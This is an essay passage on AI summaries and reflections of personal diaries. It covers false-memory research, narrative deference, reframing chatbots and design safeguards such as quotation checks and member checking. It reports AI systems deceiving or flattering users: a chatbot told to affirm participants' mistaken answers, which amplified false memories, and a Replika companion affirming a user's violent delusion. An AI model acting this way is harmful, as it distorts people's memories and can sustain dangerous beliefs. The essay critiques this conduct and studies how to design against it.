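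Suppose the diarist reads "You set a healthy boundary with your mother" and two months later writes, "Mum rang again. Kept my boundary, didn't go." The idea came from the model, but it is now in the diary in the diarist's own words. A later summary that says the writer has been keeping a boundary with their mother would therefore pass any check against the diary, and the diarist might well remember the idea as their own.

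### False memories

Remembering something that didn't happen is a different problem from forgetting who first said something. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) examines false memories. Elizabeth Loftus, one of the researchers, has shown in experiments since the 1970s how the wording of a question can alter what witnesses remember.

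Two hundred people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery. One group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the five asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

Some participants answered these questions in a written survey and others in a chat with a scripted bot. A third group talked to a language model instructed to agree with their answers and reinforce them. If someone said yes to the camera question, the model replied that they were correct and that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people then remembered.

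| Before the memory test | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed with them | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The misleading questions caused some of the false memories by themselves, and the model's agreement added about ten points compared with the scripted bot. The false memories lasted. After a week, people who had talked to the model were still more confident in their false memories than people who had answered no questions. But the group that had answered no questions remembered more false details by then, so the gap in false memories between the two groups had narrowed from about 26 points to 16.

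The experiment is a poor model of journaling because the researchers told the chatbot to confirm mistakes and the participants had watched strangers in a video. People presumably remember events in their own lives better than a robbery they watched on video, and a diarist can reread the entry.

People can also form false memories of their own lives. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of eight earlier experiments, with 423 people, in which researchers tried to implant memories of events that never happened. About 30 percent of participants formed a false memory. The figure was 46 percent when researchers included information about the participant in the suggestion, asked them to imagine the event, and used no photograph of it. These experiments didn't test AI. An AI's reflection on a diary contains plenty of information about the person, but it usually doesn't ask them to imagine a whole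 event.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI's summary of someone's own diary changes what they remember. A fairly simple experiment could have participants keep a diary for a week and then read a summary of it with one false detail, such as a visit that didn't take place. A month later, the researchers would ask them about the week without showing them the diary or the summary.

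### Changes over months

A false detail is easier to test for than a change in self-narrative, which can happen while the person remembers every event correctly. *The House with a Million Windows* comes closest to measuring such a change. Its 40 participants, adults in Britain and Ireland, wrote about something in their lives that still felt unresolved. A model retold each story three times in the style of well-known literature, such as *Pride and Prejudice*, and participants then wrote it again in their own words.

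The participants also filled in a questionnaire, before and after, about how strongly they use stories to make sense of who they are. The average score rose from 4.55 to 4.75, mainly because of higher scores on the questions about positive themes and about reasoning from one's past. The second versions of the stories were more positive overall, but they also scored higher for sadness, anger and fear, so they had become more emotional in general.

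The session typically took less than an hour and there was no control group, so writing the same story twice may account for some of the change. The questionnaire measures how much people rely on stories, not whether they now tell a different one. The retellings were also unusual, since few people would mistake a Jane Austen pastiche for their own thoughts. One expert who tried the system said it helped them find their own voice in opposition to the famous ones. That is harder to do with a plausible summary in the diarist's own style.

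Long use could also change whose version people trust. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that an AI with a detailed, searchable record has an advantage over a person relying on memory, so that a summary beginning "You usually respond..." can shape how the person understands the past. This is an argument without data of its own, although a man in Yun and colleagues' study did begin to doubt his own survey answer after reading a model's explanation of his values. (Letting someone else's account of one's experience take authority over one's own is called narrative deference, and whether it is ever justified is a separate question.)

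*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people interact with computers, counts 30 studies that treat the self as an evolving life story. But none of the studies described here followed people's self-narratives for months, and the longest observed its participants for ten days. *Significant Other AI* (2025), which proposes AI companions that support a person's sense of identity, acknowledges that the evidence for such effects is limited. It suggests diary studies lasting 8 to 12 weeks, with questionnaires on how clearly people understand themselves and interviews about their lives.

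Such a study would need a comparison group that kept a diary without AI, because journaling alone can change how people tell their stories. It would also need to record every reflection so that researchers could trace where a phrase came from. If "boundary" appeared in the diarist's second interview, but not in the first interview or in the diary before the app used it, the app would be the likely source. The comparison group would show how often people pick up such words anyway, from friends, books or a therapist.

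## When a reflection should go beyond the person's own account

If the diarist picks up the word "boundary" from an app, the harm depends partly on whether the app should have offered the word. Some people would say a model should only restate what the person wrote, because the story is theirs to tell. Others would let it interpret, because people misread themselves and an outsider may notice what they miss. The most permissive view is that it may also reframe the story, because feeling better matters more to most people than an exact record.

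### The case for only restating

Rogers wanted listeners to restate what clients said because he thought clients know more about themselves than the therapist does. A newer argument, which doesn't depend on that belief, is that a person can lose something by accepting even a correct interpretation on the listener's authority.

The philosopher Byrne (2024) calls this narrative deference. An ill person might defer to their parents to keep a coherent life story, to a doctor because the situation is overwhelming, or to a partner who looks after them to avoid conflict. Byrne accepts that deferring can benefit people, but thinks it makes their most basic sense of self vulnerable.

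Deferring to someone else's account can also be reasonable. Someone who has just had a seizure doesn't remember it, so they rely on a partner who watched it. A chatbot hasn't witnessed the events it is told about, and Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, concedes that it can't fill in those a person has forgotten. Osler still expects people to defer to it, because they talk to it as if it were another person and also trust it as an impartial piece of technology. If a friend says you were brave to raise a problem at work, you know the friend likes you, but the same remark from a chatbot can look like an impartial judgment. This fits Cheng and colleagues' result that flattering advice had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

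A worse possibility is narrative gaslighting, a term Osler takes from the philosopher Regina Fabry. It means undermining someone's confidence that they can give a reliable account of their own life. A gaslighter might dispute what the person remembers, how they connect events, or the word they use for what happened, for example by insisting that what they call harassment was only teasing.

Whether a model can gaslight anyone depends on whether gaslighting requires intent, which philosophers dispute. Kirk-Giannini notes that theories without an intent requirement may be easier to apply, because nobody has to establish the speaker's motives. But some of them risk including ordinary disagreement. Anyone who contradicts you forces you to choose between changing your mind and concluding that they are wrong, so a model's correction of a date could count as gaslighting. The word fits better when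 a model repeatedly undermines someone's trust in their own account, which one bad summary doesn't do.

In Osler's own example, a phone turns a family's Christmas photos into a short video with sentimental music, which suggests, without any argument, that the family is loving. Someone who remembers a relationship as abusive might start to doubt that memory when all the stored pictures show affection.

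The example also shows that restating protects the person's authority only if the source is a fair sample of what they would say. Every photo in the video is real. Similarly, if someone wrote in their diary mainly on good days, a summary could restate each entry accurately and still contradict what they remember of the year.

### What people don't know about themselves

One reason to interpret is that people are often wrong about why they do things. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. The diarist might likewise be sincere but wrong in saying that the car kept them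 from visiting their mother.

People may also be unsure what they feel. The philosophical essay *Can you gaslight yourself?* cites work that questions how reliably we know our own emotions through introspection. So someone who writes "I was fine about it, mostly" could be honest but mistaken.

This is a good reason not to treat diarists as infallible, but it gives less support to the model's alternative. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behavior using common ideas about what usually causes what, and that onlookers who hear about the situation tend to explain it the same way. A language model relies on the same ideas, so its guess about Saturday may repeat the diarist's mistake or replace it with a different cliché. The diarist at least knows many things about the week that the model doesn't.

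An outsider is more useful when they have evidence of their own. Osler says her sister would confirm that Osler is a bossy older sister but would question a claim that she is a quiet one. Her sister can do this because she has known Osler for years, whereas a chatbot usually has only what the user chose to tell it.

Osler worries about deference, but also about the opposite problem, that people may have too much control over the story. They can choose what to disclose and keep prompting until an agreeable chatbot supports the version they prefer. This feels like confirmation from someone else, although they have largely confirmed it themselves. If a cruel person described themselves as self-sacrificing, the chatbot would repeat that description. A model that only restated their words would do the same, though less enthusiastically.

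A long record can provide some of the outside evidence that a chatbot otherwise lacks. Osler discusses the philosopher Anna Bortolan's suggestion that digital records can support people's sense of who they are during depression. For example, someone in a low period may struggle to believe it will end, but a mood tracker could show them that earlier ones passed within a few weeks. An observation like "You've had four spells like this since January, and none lasted longer than three weeks" goes beyond any single entry, but the person can check it against the dates. The dates can't confirm a causal claim such as "You become depressed when you feel rejected."

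Even a correct interpretation can do harm if it is too neat. Osler draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that the pleasant feeling of understanding something encourages people to stop inquiring, whether or not they have understood it. "Underneath, you seem afraid of not being good enough" appears to explain both the drink with Dan and the missed visit. A diarist who accepts it may not ask what they were avoiding on Saturday.

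The evidence therefore supports fairly limited interpretation. An interpretation is easiest to defend when the person asked for it, the entries support it, and the person can reject it without having to argue with an AI that seems to know them better than they know themselves.

### Relief and reframing

Someone who opens a journal after a terrible day may just want to sleep and not care whether the result is an accurate record. If an AI's kinder version of the day helps, it seems fussy to object that the person didn't write it.

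The argument is stronger than it first appears because harsh thoughts are often inaccurate. A person who writes "Everyone at work thinks I'm an idiot" after one awkward meeting has probably exaggerated, and a gentler version may be closer to the truth. In cognitive restructuring, a core technique of cognitive behavioral therapy, the client tests a harsh thought against the evidence before replacing it, and may feel better because they see the situation more accurately.

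*Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model could do this. The researchers worked with five mental health professionals to design a GPT-4 chatbot. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23, none with severe symptoms of depression or anxiety, had 95 conversations with it. Four other professionals then read the conversations and commented aloud.

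The reviewers liked much of what they read. The chatbot followed the steps of the technique, sounded natural and acknowledged people's feelings. One reviewer said they would ask similar questions, and another praised the chatbot for drawing out evidence for and against a thought.

They objected mostly to what the chatbot treated as a problem. One reviewer pointed out that anger at someone is natural in certain situations, but the chatbot tried to challenge it as if it rested on a faulty belief. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the chatbot was designed to prioritize finding and correcting negative feelings. Anger can be useful, for instance by alerting people that someone is treating them badly, and they lose that warning if a reframing removes the anger.

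The chatbot also got some feelings wrong before it began to reframe them. When a user said they were embarrassed, it called the experience "tough", and a reviewer objected that "embarrassment is just that—embarrassment." The chatbot took "maybe" as agreement, although another reviewer said that clients who say "maybe" are often closer to no. A human therapist would usually stop and ask about the doubt.

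Some of the AI's encouragement did not fit what users had said. It answered "That's a great example!" to a user who had barely given one. A reviewer of another conversation said that such positivity can feel invalidating when it "doesn't undo the fact that these other people are being mean to me."

These comments don't measure how often the faults occurred or whether the users felt better. The chatbot also ran on an old model and was designed for restructuring, so it would naturally tend to find thoughts to restructure. But the objections weaken the idea that a model must choose between relief and exactness. To correct an exaggerated thought, a model needs evidence that the thought is exaggerated, and one diary entry often doesn't provide it. If colleagues really think the writer is an idiot, telling the writer otherwise won't help for long.

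The reviewers preferred to let people reach the kinder thought themselves, which a finished reflection gives them no chance to do. One said a leading question is sometimes necessary but works better "if the client can get there first". Another advised against ending questions with "right?", because anxious people tend to agree in order to please.

Reframing is easier to justify when someone requests it as a separate exercise than when it appears in a summary of their week, because someone who requests it knows which version is the record and which is the encouragement. They can also decide for themselves whether the relief matters more to them than the ownership they may lose.

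### When the system remembers more than the person

These arguments change when a system has years of someone's entries and can search them in seconds. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* describes the resulting imbalance as structural, because it exists even if the company respects privacy and never misuses the record. In one of its examples, an AI financial adviser reminds a user that last year they said they regretted their impulsive January purchases. The reminder is helpful, but it also makes the AI the authority on what the user has said.

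Diarists can check an AI's interpretation more easily than most users, since they can usually open the same entries, but few will reread 365 of them to check one sentence. Users are at a greater disadvantage when a system relies on a profile built from old conversations, because they may have no easy way to find out which remark led to which conclusion.

A record like this strengthens the case for interpreting, since the model may find a real pattern that the person has forgotten. If the model can point to the entries that mention a headache, it makes sense to accept its count, but that is no reason to accept its interpretation of what the headaches mean.

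A model can also quote an entry from six years ago accurately and still hold the writer to an opinion they have outgrown. The paper argues that people depend on each other to forget, because forgetting makes it easier to forgive and to become someone different. Osler gives a related case, in which someone whose diaries and artwork document many years of depression finds it hard to start thinking of themselves as happy.

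The paper predicts that a moderate amount of AI memory improves well-being, but that beyond some point more memory does harm. It suggests that the system occasionally ask whether an old goal still matters to the user. A journaling app could ask a similar question before describing someone as "still working on" a problem they last mentioned two years ago.

The company can also change what the system does with the record. Osler retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Clowes about Otto, a man with early Alzheimer's disease who relies on an app to remember his favorite places in New York. After an update, the free version stops storing them and recommends tourist attractions instead. A journaling app could keep every entry and still suddenly change its portrait of a user by switching to a new model. A user who relied on the portrait might mistake the difference for a change in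 themselves.

### Danger, delusion and abuse

The arguments so far depend on the person being safe and broadly in touch with reality. When their words suggest otherwise, only reflecting those words back can be a serious failure.

Suppose an entry includes the line "They'd all be better off without me." A weekly summary that listed "feeling like a burden" between a lost job and a 5k run would be fairly faithful, but it would be a terrible response because it would treat a possible warning sign of suicide as a routine event. The model should respond to the line directly, ask about it if it can, and direct the writer to people who can help. It shouldn't soften the line to "a hard week for your confidence," which could hide the warning from the writer and from anyone they later show the summary to.

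Wang and colleagues prepared for this risk by using a separate GPT-4 prompt to scan users' messages for signs of self-harm or extreme distress. If it found any, the chatbot offered crisis resources. The researchers also read the logs several times a day. They cite an earlier result in which a model detected suicidal thoughts with 82 percent accuracy, which would produce many false alarms in ordinary diaries. Suppose one entry in 100 contains suicidal thoughts, and a detector correctly classifies 82 percent of the entries that do and 82 percent of those that don't. In 1,000 entries, it would catch about 8 of the 10 real cases and wrongly flag about 178 others, so only about one flag in 23 would be correct. One unneeded helpline number does little harm, but someone who gets one every time they copy out a sad lyric may stop writing honestly.

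When a person has delusions, their account may be sincere, detailed and false. In 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who had gone to Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a highly trained assassin and was later diagnosed with psychosis. Osler describes how Chail's Replika chatbot companion, Sarai, affirmed this belief and reassured him about his abilities. One case can't show how much the chatbot contributed, but Osler also cites a growing number of reports of delusions that chatbot conversations seem to have sustained.

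Sarai did more than restate, so the case isn't direct evidence against restating. But careless restating can have a similar effect. If someone writes that the neighbors are sending them messages through the radiator, the summary "Your neighbors contacted you through the radiator again" presents the belief as fact. "You wrote that the neighbors were sending you messages, and you sounded frightened" is faithful to the entry without endorsing the belief, if the entry does sound frightened. If the fear is growing or the writer is planning to confront the neighbors, the model should also say that it sees no evidence for the messages and encourage the writer to talk to a doctor or someone they trust. Osler's examples make a good case against agreeing with a delusion, but they can't show which reply would work best.

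Abuse is a hard case for the argument that a model should defer to people's authority over their own accounts. Suppose someone writes, "He grabbed my arm, but I was late again, so it was my own fault." A model that defers to the writer would repeat the self-blame along with the event. But Byrne points out that people sometimes defer to a partner to keep the peace, so what looks like the writer's own view may have come from the partner.

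Reframing the event as "He was worried about you" would be worse, because it makes an excuse that even the writer didn't make. A single line also isn't enough evidence to call the whole relationship abusive. A better reply would describe the event in plain words, present the self-blame as the writer's own view, and add that being late doesn't justify someone grabbing them. That moral judgment belongs in the reply even though it isn't in the entry.

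Practical advice can be risky too. One professional in Wang and colleagues' study worried that a chatbot might tell a user to talk to someone who turns out to be physically abusive. An automatic summary can also put the user at risk if it appears on a device shared with an abusive partner.

Exceptions are risky because almost any interpretation can be presented as concern. A model that may override the writer's account whenever it infers a problem will find problems in many ordinary weeks, as the chatbot did with anger. An exception is much safer when it is based on something the person wrote, such as a wish to die or an act of violence, than when it is based on a problem the model only infers.

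### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address and remain faithful to human intent.

A summary can be faithful to a person's intent but not to their words. If someone wants cheering up, a flattering summary of their diary might serve their intent but misrepresent what they wrote. Two of the Spec's other values count against such a summary, and against any reflection that presents a guess as an observation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about, and should strengthen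 people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so substitutes its own judgment. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it and help them think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't treat its guess about what a diarist felt as something the diarist has said. The email case is easier, though, because the user can still choose whether to send it.

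OpenAI's general reason for this restraint is respect for human autonomy. In March 2026, it argued that if its models chose which instructions to follow based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions at a very broad level.

Under the new Spec, models should also use what they remember about a user without overgeneralizing or revealing private information. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes one of the Spec's examples, in which a user who has privately told ChatGPT she is pregnant later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A harder case would be a woman who had a miscarriage in March and later asks for a summary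 of her year. It might be tactful to leave the miscarriage out, but the summary might then be missing the most important thing that happened to her.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out even white lies. It still allows Claude to choose what to emphasize and to frame things compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead. Anthropic also tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage a reliance on it that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue.

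Neither approach settles what a model should do with a diary. Permission to choose what to emphasize matters little when someone asks a factual question, but a summary is made almost entirely of such choices. The phrase "a healthy boundary" might also pass as compassionate framing, and the model doesn't know enough about Saturday to tell whether it misleads.

The documents also describe what the companies intend, which can differ from what their models do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

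Journaling apps add another party, the developer. Under the Spec, developers direct how their applications behave within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model within the limits the developer sets. A developer can therefore ask for an encouraging weekly review that highlights the user's wins. If the app generates that review without the user asking for it, the developer's request may be the only instruction the model has.

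## Methods for keeping a reflection close to the words

Besides writing a good prompt, the developer of a journaling app can decide when the model reads the diary, what evidence it must show before making a claim, and where its guesses go afterwards.

### Waiting until the writer has finished

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), who are not the DiaryMate team, compared six apps in *Reflective Agency*: Day One, Mindsera, Rosebud, Replika, Wysa and Youper. Mindsera and Rosebud showed users an AI overview as soon as they finished an entry. The researchers worry that users then read an AI's interpretation of their day before they have reread the entry or had second thoughts.

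Five proposed principles for AI reflection tools draw on Aristotle and on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. Insights should start with the user, and the tool should leave an experience open to several interpretations. It should also adapt to the user's state, show how it reached its output, and support the user's growth over time.

The researchers then surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen wanted to initiate their reflections themselves, always or most of the time. One said that journaling loses its value if something "tells me what I'm supposed to feel".

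One drawback of waiting is that many people want a quick response. When the 20 people surveyed could pick more than one time for feedback, seven chose while they were writing, five chose right after an entry, and only four chose on request. The survey is too small to show how common these preferences are, and it didn't test whether a later summary changes what people conclude about their day. A button is a reasonable compromise, because the app responds only when the writer presses it, and someone who wants a response at once can get one.

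### Fixing the facts before interpreting them

The same record can support different summaries, depending on what the person wants from it. *Supporting The Many Lives of Personal Data with Rebite* (Li and Epstein, 2026) describes a food journal built around this idea. Users photograph their meals and choose a goal, such as losing weight. GPT-4o estimates which foods are on the plate and how much of each, and the software looks up the nutrients in a US government database. The model then explains what the meal means for the goal. If the user changes the goal, the system reinterprets all the old meals.

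Li and Epstein wanted the recorded facts to stay the same when the goal changed. Otherwise, users couldn't tell a new interpretation of a meal from a new account of what they had eaten. Rebite only partly achieves this because it reruns the model on every photo, and the model could estimate a portion differently the second time.

Twenty-one people used Rebite for a week and switched goals after four days. One cyclist had logged a pasta dinner after a ride. He received praise for the carbohydrates under his recovery goal and a warning about them under his blood sugar goal. He decided to eat them on training days. Others disliked having their past reinterpreted. One man said it felt as if something he had done "was being judged as wrong". The findings come mainly from interviews, so they show how people responded to the interpretations, not whether those were accurate.

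Faithfulness is easier to achieve in a diary app, which can store the writer's exact words without estimating anything. Suppose someone writes that they told their mother they would visit on Saturday but didn't go, and that they went for a run on Sunday. A summary might begin with the run if the writer wants to get fitter, or with the missed visit if they want to be closer to their mother. Either summary should report that they said they would visit and didn't. The goal also has to come from the writer, not the developer.

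### Quotations and dates

Once the words are fixed, the app can make the model pick out the lines it will use before it writes anything. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) uses this order to grade therapy sessions. For each skill on a checklist, the model copies one or two relevant passages from the transcript, or returns an empty list if there are none. It then judges whether the passages meet the criterion, and then gives a score. This order keeps the model from choosing a score first and then looking for a justification. The empty list is the useful part for a diary, because a model that had to find a line about fear before mentioning fear would find none in this week's entry.

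Models sometimes invent quotations. *Story Ribbons* (2025) describes a system that extracts quotations from literature. On average, 97 percent of its quotations from plays were real, compared with only 85 percent from other human-written works. Software can catch an invented quotation by searching the source for the same words, which takes very little computation.

A real quotation can still mislead if it is cut short. The diarist did write "I was fine about it", but the quotation left out the last word of the sentence, which changed its meaning. Quoting to the end of the sentence would prevent this.

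Linking each claim to a dated entry also helps prevent a model from putting real people and places into an invented scene. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) measured how common this error can be. She had used ChatGPT to write 366 short "memories" of her own life, one for each day of the year. Its documented instructions contained only a template, two sample days and a quotation for each day, not her records. An AI auditor then compared each entry with her memoirs, talks and other documents.

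The auditor could confirm the main scene in only 12 of the entries. Her records contradicted 19, and another 227 put real people or settings into scenes that the auditor could not trace. Several entries mentioned children she doesn't have. When newer models wrote entries from the same instructions, none of the entries passed. When the models also received excerpts from her records, 83.3 percent of their entries still failed.

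A failed check doesn't prove a scene is false, since many events leave no record. Asking for a memoir also invites more invention than asking for a summary. But the result suggests giving a model the source is not enough. The gain can be much smaller in other fields. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, gave three models extra material from a medical research database when they summarized clinical trials. This raised an automatic faithfulness score by only 0.013.

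Links to entries help only if the entries support the claims. Thirteen of the 20 people in Kim and colleagues' survey said that transparency, such as clear references, would make them trust a journaling tool more. That trust is a risk when a claim cites the date of an entry that doesn't support it. Rebite's weekly feedback lists the meals behind each claim and shows whether each meal supports the goal. A diary app could do the same with sentences from entries, though the page would be more crowded.

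### Said, felt or inferred

A date shows only where a claim comes from, so the model can also show how much it added by labeling each statement. "Said" means the person reported it, "felt" means they named the feeling themselves, and "inferred" means the model added it.

| Statement in a draft | Label | Words behind it |
|---|---|---|
| You told your mother you'd come on Saturday. | Said | "Said I'd come Saturday" |
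| You were fine about Dan getting the job, mostly. | Felt | "I was fine about it, mostly" |
| Part of you minded. | Inferred | "mostly" |
| You set a healthy boundary. | Inferred | None |
| You're afraid of not being good enough. | Inferred | None |

The app should delete any inference that the person's words don't support. An inference such as "Part of you minded" can stay if it is worded as a guess.

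These labels are untested on diaries, and models are unreliable judges of their own guesses. Renze's audit also suggests keeping the categories simple. Two other AI raters confirmed her main result, but agreement on which of four categories an entry belonged to was only fair to moderate, partly because the rules didn't define what counted as a real "setting". The first distinction to get right is between what the person wrote and what the model added.

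Printed labels would make a reflection read like a form, so the software can hide them and use ordinary phrases such as "you wrote" and "perhaps" instead.

### Hedges and contradictions

A prompt can tell the model to respect the writer's voice so that it keeps words like "mostly". Van Nuenen's study of rewritten personal stories compared a prompt that asked models to improve the story while preserving its meaning with one that asked them to preserve "the author's voice and emotional tone". With the second prompt, the changes in style were 32 percent smaller but went in the same direction.

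The prompt was better at stopping the models from adding things, such as dramatic or literary phrases, than at stopping them from removing contractions and the word "I". Hedges are also easy to lose, because a sentence often reads more smoothly without them. A program could compare each sentence of a summary with its source and flag a missing "mostly", "maybe" or "I suppose". Requiring every hedge would make the summary vague and tiring, though, so the check should be strictest for statements about feelings and motives.

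A reflection should also preserve contradictions. If someone loves their job on Tuesday and wants to quit on Friday, a model may reduce this to "mixed feelings about work". Li and Epstein advise against blending conflicting goals into a single score, because their participants reasoned about the conflict. One woman received feedback that was positive about the protein and omega-3 in her salmon but raised a concern about its sodium. She concluded that healthy food "can be both good and bad". Quoting both Tuesday and Friday takes more space than "mixed feelings", but it lets the writer ask what happened in between.

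### Asking a question or offering two readings

When a person's words leave something unclear, a model can ask about it instead of guessing. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* (Nevedal, Kowalski and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that researchers ask clarifying questions during an interview and not rely on participants to review the findings later.

People may welcome a question about their life more than one meant to repair an AI's mistake. When Kim and colleagues asked 20 people what an AI should do after misinterpreting an entry, 11 wanted an easy way to correct it and nobody chose a follow-up question. But 10 wanted insightful questions when discussing a challenge in their lives, though they could pick several options for that situation.

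It is easy to ask too many questions, as the models did when they continued real therapy sessions. A question can also contain a guess. "What were you afraid of on Saturday?" assumes the person was afraid, and asking "How was Saturday?" avoids that assumption.

If the model does interpret, it can offer two readings so that neither looks like a finding. For example, it might say that perhaps the diarist wanted Saturday free, or perhaps the noise in the car worried them. The readings have to differ in substance, so "you felt hurt" and "you felt rejected" would count as one guess. At least one reading should usually be mundane.

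Seventeen of the 20 people in the survey valued tools that leave room for their own interpretation, but this doesn't mean they want to be offered two readings. Rebite's users saw their meals under only one goal at a time. Offering two readings also doubles the guesswork, and the writer may pick whichever is kinder.

### Checking the draft with a second model

Before the writer sees the draft, a second model can compare it with the entries, checking each part of a statement separately. The checker in *FECT* (2025), a study of AI claims about call center conversations, splits "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four claims: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery caused the annoyance. In a reflection on a diary, checking the causal claim separately could catch a connection that the entries don't support.

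Most of the evidence for checkers comes from other kinds of text. In medical notes, a judge that worked from a list of facts found more omissions than an ordinary judge but still missed most of them. A checker is also limited by the record it works from. Renze's auditor repeatedly flagged statements about her education as false, but she confirmed that they were true, and her rulings took precedence. A second model adds expense and delay, and in a case like this it can't replace asking the person.

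### Member checking

Researchers who interview people have long used member checking, in which they give participants the transcript of their interview, or the researchers' interpretation of it, and invite corrections. The methodologists Lincoln and Guba recommended it in 1985 to make such research more credible.

People who receive a transcript of their interview mostly polish it. In *Interviewee Transcript Review*, Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009) sent transcripts to 51 officials, experts and advocates in Canadian health care. Twenty-two replied, and 16 of them made changes. They corrected 39 transcription errors, but also reworded 204 passages, removed 39 statements and added 43. Two removed statements that the researchers considered particularly important or controversial. Most of the revised transcripts no longer matched what people had said. Some participants admitted they hadn't read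 theirs carefully because it was too long.

Other studies had even fewer corrections. In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression* (2021), only 7 of 31 participants chose to review a transcript, and none of their changes affected the analysis. In *The psychological process and support needs of HIV-positive individuals* (2026), 12 of 15 people approved their transcripts unchanged.

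Reviewing an interpretation is closer to what a diarist does with a reflection. In *Member checking* (2016), Birt, Scott and colleagues describe interviewing 63 people with melanoma, a serious skin cancer, and later posting a four-page report of the study's themes to 50 of them. The report included quotations and space for comments, and the cover letter explained that the results weren't final. Twenty-eight people returned it, and most agreed with its statements. One person wrote "not in my case" in response to the statement that people sometimes think a change in their skin isn't serious enough for a doctor.

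Birt and colleagues took the agreement as support for their results. They also cite a worry that patients may accept a researcher's account the way they would accept a doctor's decision. People might defer to an AI in the same way.

Member checking seems to work better as a conversation. In *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies* (2025), six participants in an Indigenous health study in British Columbia went through the analysis with the researchers, using colored markers and paper. The researchers then revised concepts that didn't match the participants' experience.

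For *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues (2026) held 18 sessions with 88 people in and around a national park in Vietnam. They found the discussion more valuable than any confirmation that the results were true. Fifty-two of the 88 had not taken part in the earlier research, so they could judge whether the findings fit their community but not whether the researchers had understood their words.

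A review by Thomas, who taught research methods at the University of Auckland, found little evidence that member checks improve research findings, but the checks are still useful for getting people's approval to quote them.

#### Approving the wrong account

People's approval of an account is weaker evidence that it is faithful when the account flatters them. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* (2025) reports that student teachers accepted overly positive feedback more readily than overly negative feedback. Lee's participants did much the same with made-up predictions. The diarist might well approve "a healthy boundary" because it is flattering.

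People can also reject an account that is true to what they said. *Because my brain isn't as active as it should be* (2018), a study of people with a progressive brain condition, gives two reasons. People may misremember their original account, or their view of events may have changed since. Both could apply to anyone who reads a summary of their own diary from last year.

An app should ask about specific claims. *Using qualitative Health Research methods to improve patient and public involvement* (2018) suggests the question "have I understood correctly what you intended to communicate to me?", which asks the person to compare the account with what they meant. "Does this sound like you?" is closer to what Forer asked his students, who approved a horoscope even though they had all received the same one.

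The person should also be able to accept some claims in a reflection and reject others. Li and Epstein propose this for Rebite, whose users had to accept the whole reinterpretation or start again. Eleven of the 20 people in Kim and colleagues' survey were open to an AI's suggestions but wanted the final say on what the journal recorded.

The app should save corrections beside the original entry without replacing it. If the diarist decides in December that they were completely fine about Dan's job, the app should save that as their view in December and keep what they wrote the week it happened.

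All this takes effort, and the low response rates suggest that many people won't bother. An app shouldn't count silence as agreement.

### Storing guesses apart from facts

An app can store the person's entries, which the model can read but not change, separately from the model's guesses. It saves each guess with the date, the lines it was based on, and whether the person accepted, rejected or ignored it. Later reflections can cite only the entries as evidence, so a fear that the model made up in March can't be presented in June as an established pattern.

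Renze's audit followed the same rule by excluding the AI-written book and her ChatGPT logs from the records it used for checking, because invented details can't be verified against the text they came from. No comparable test has measured how much separate storage helps a journaling app.

A guess that the person accepts still isn't something they wrote. If the diarist agrees that part of them minded about the job, the app should record that they agreed when asked, and not add "I minded" to their diary. The drawback is that the app will seem to know its user less well and will sometimes ask about things it could have guessed.

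### Adding something without guessing

An app that applies all these methods strictly may just repeat the diary, much as one blogger's AI portrait only linked points that were already there. Many users want more. In Kim and colleagues' survey, all 20 people said it was at least moderately helpful for AI to expand on their entries, which included offering interpretations as well as prompts. Fifteen said the same of condensing entries into summaries and tags. One person wanted "that aha moment when I see a pattern".

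Without guessing at motives, a model can point out things in the text that the writer may have missed, such as a word that keeps coming back or a subject that the writer raises and drops. For example, "You've mentioned the house in six entries since August, but never why your mother rings about it" could surprise the writer, who could check it in a few minutes.

### Rebuilding the reflection

If a strict checker deletes everything in the original reflection that the week's diary doesn't support, one claim survives:

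> You got back to running.

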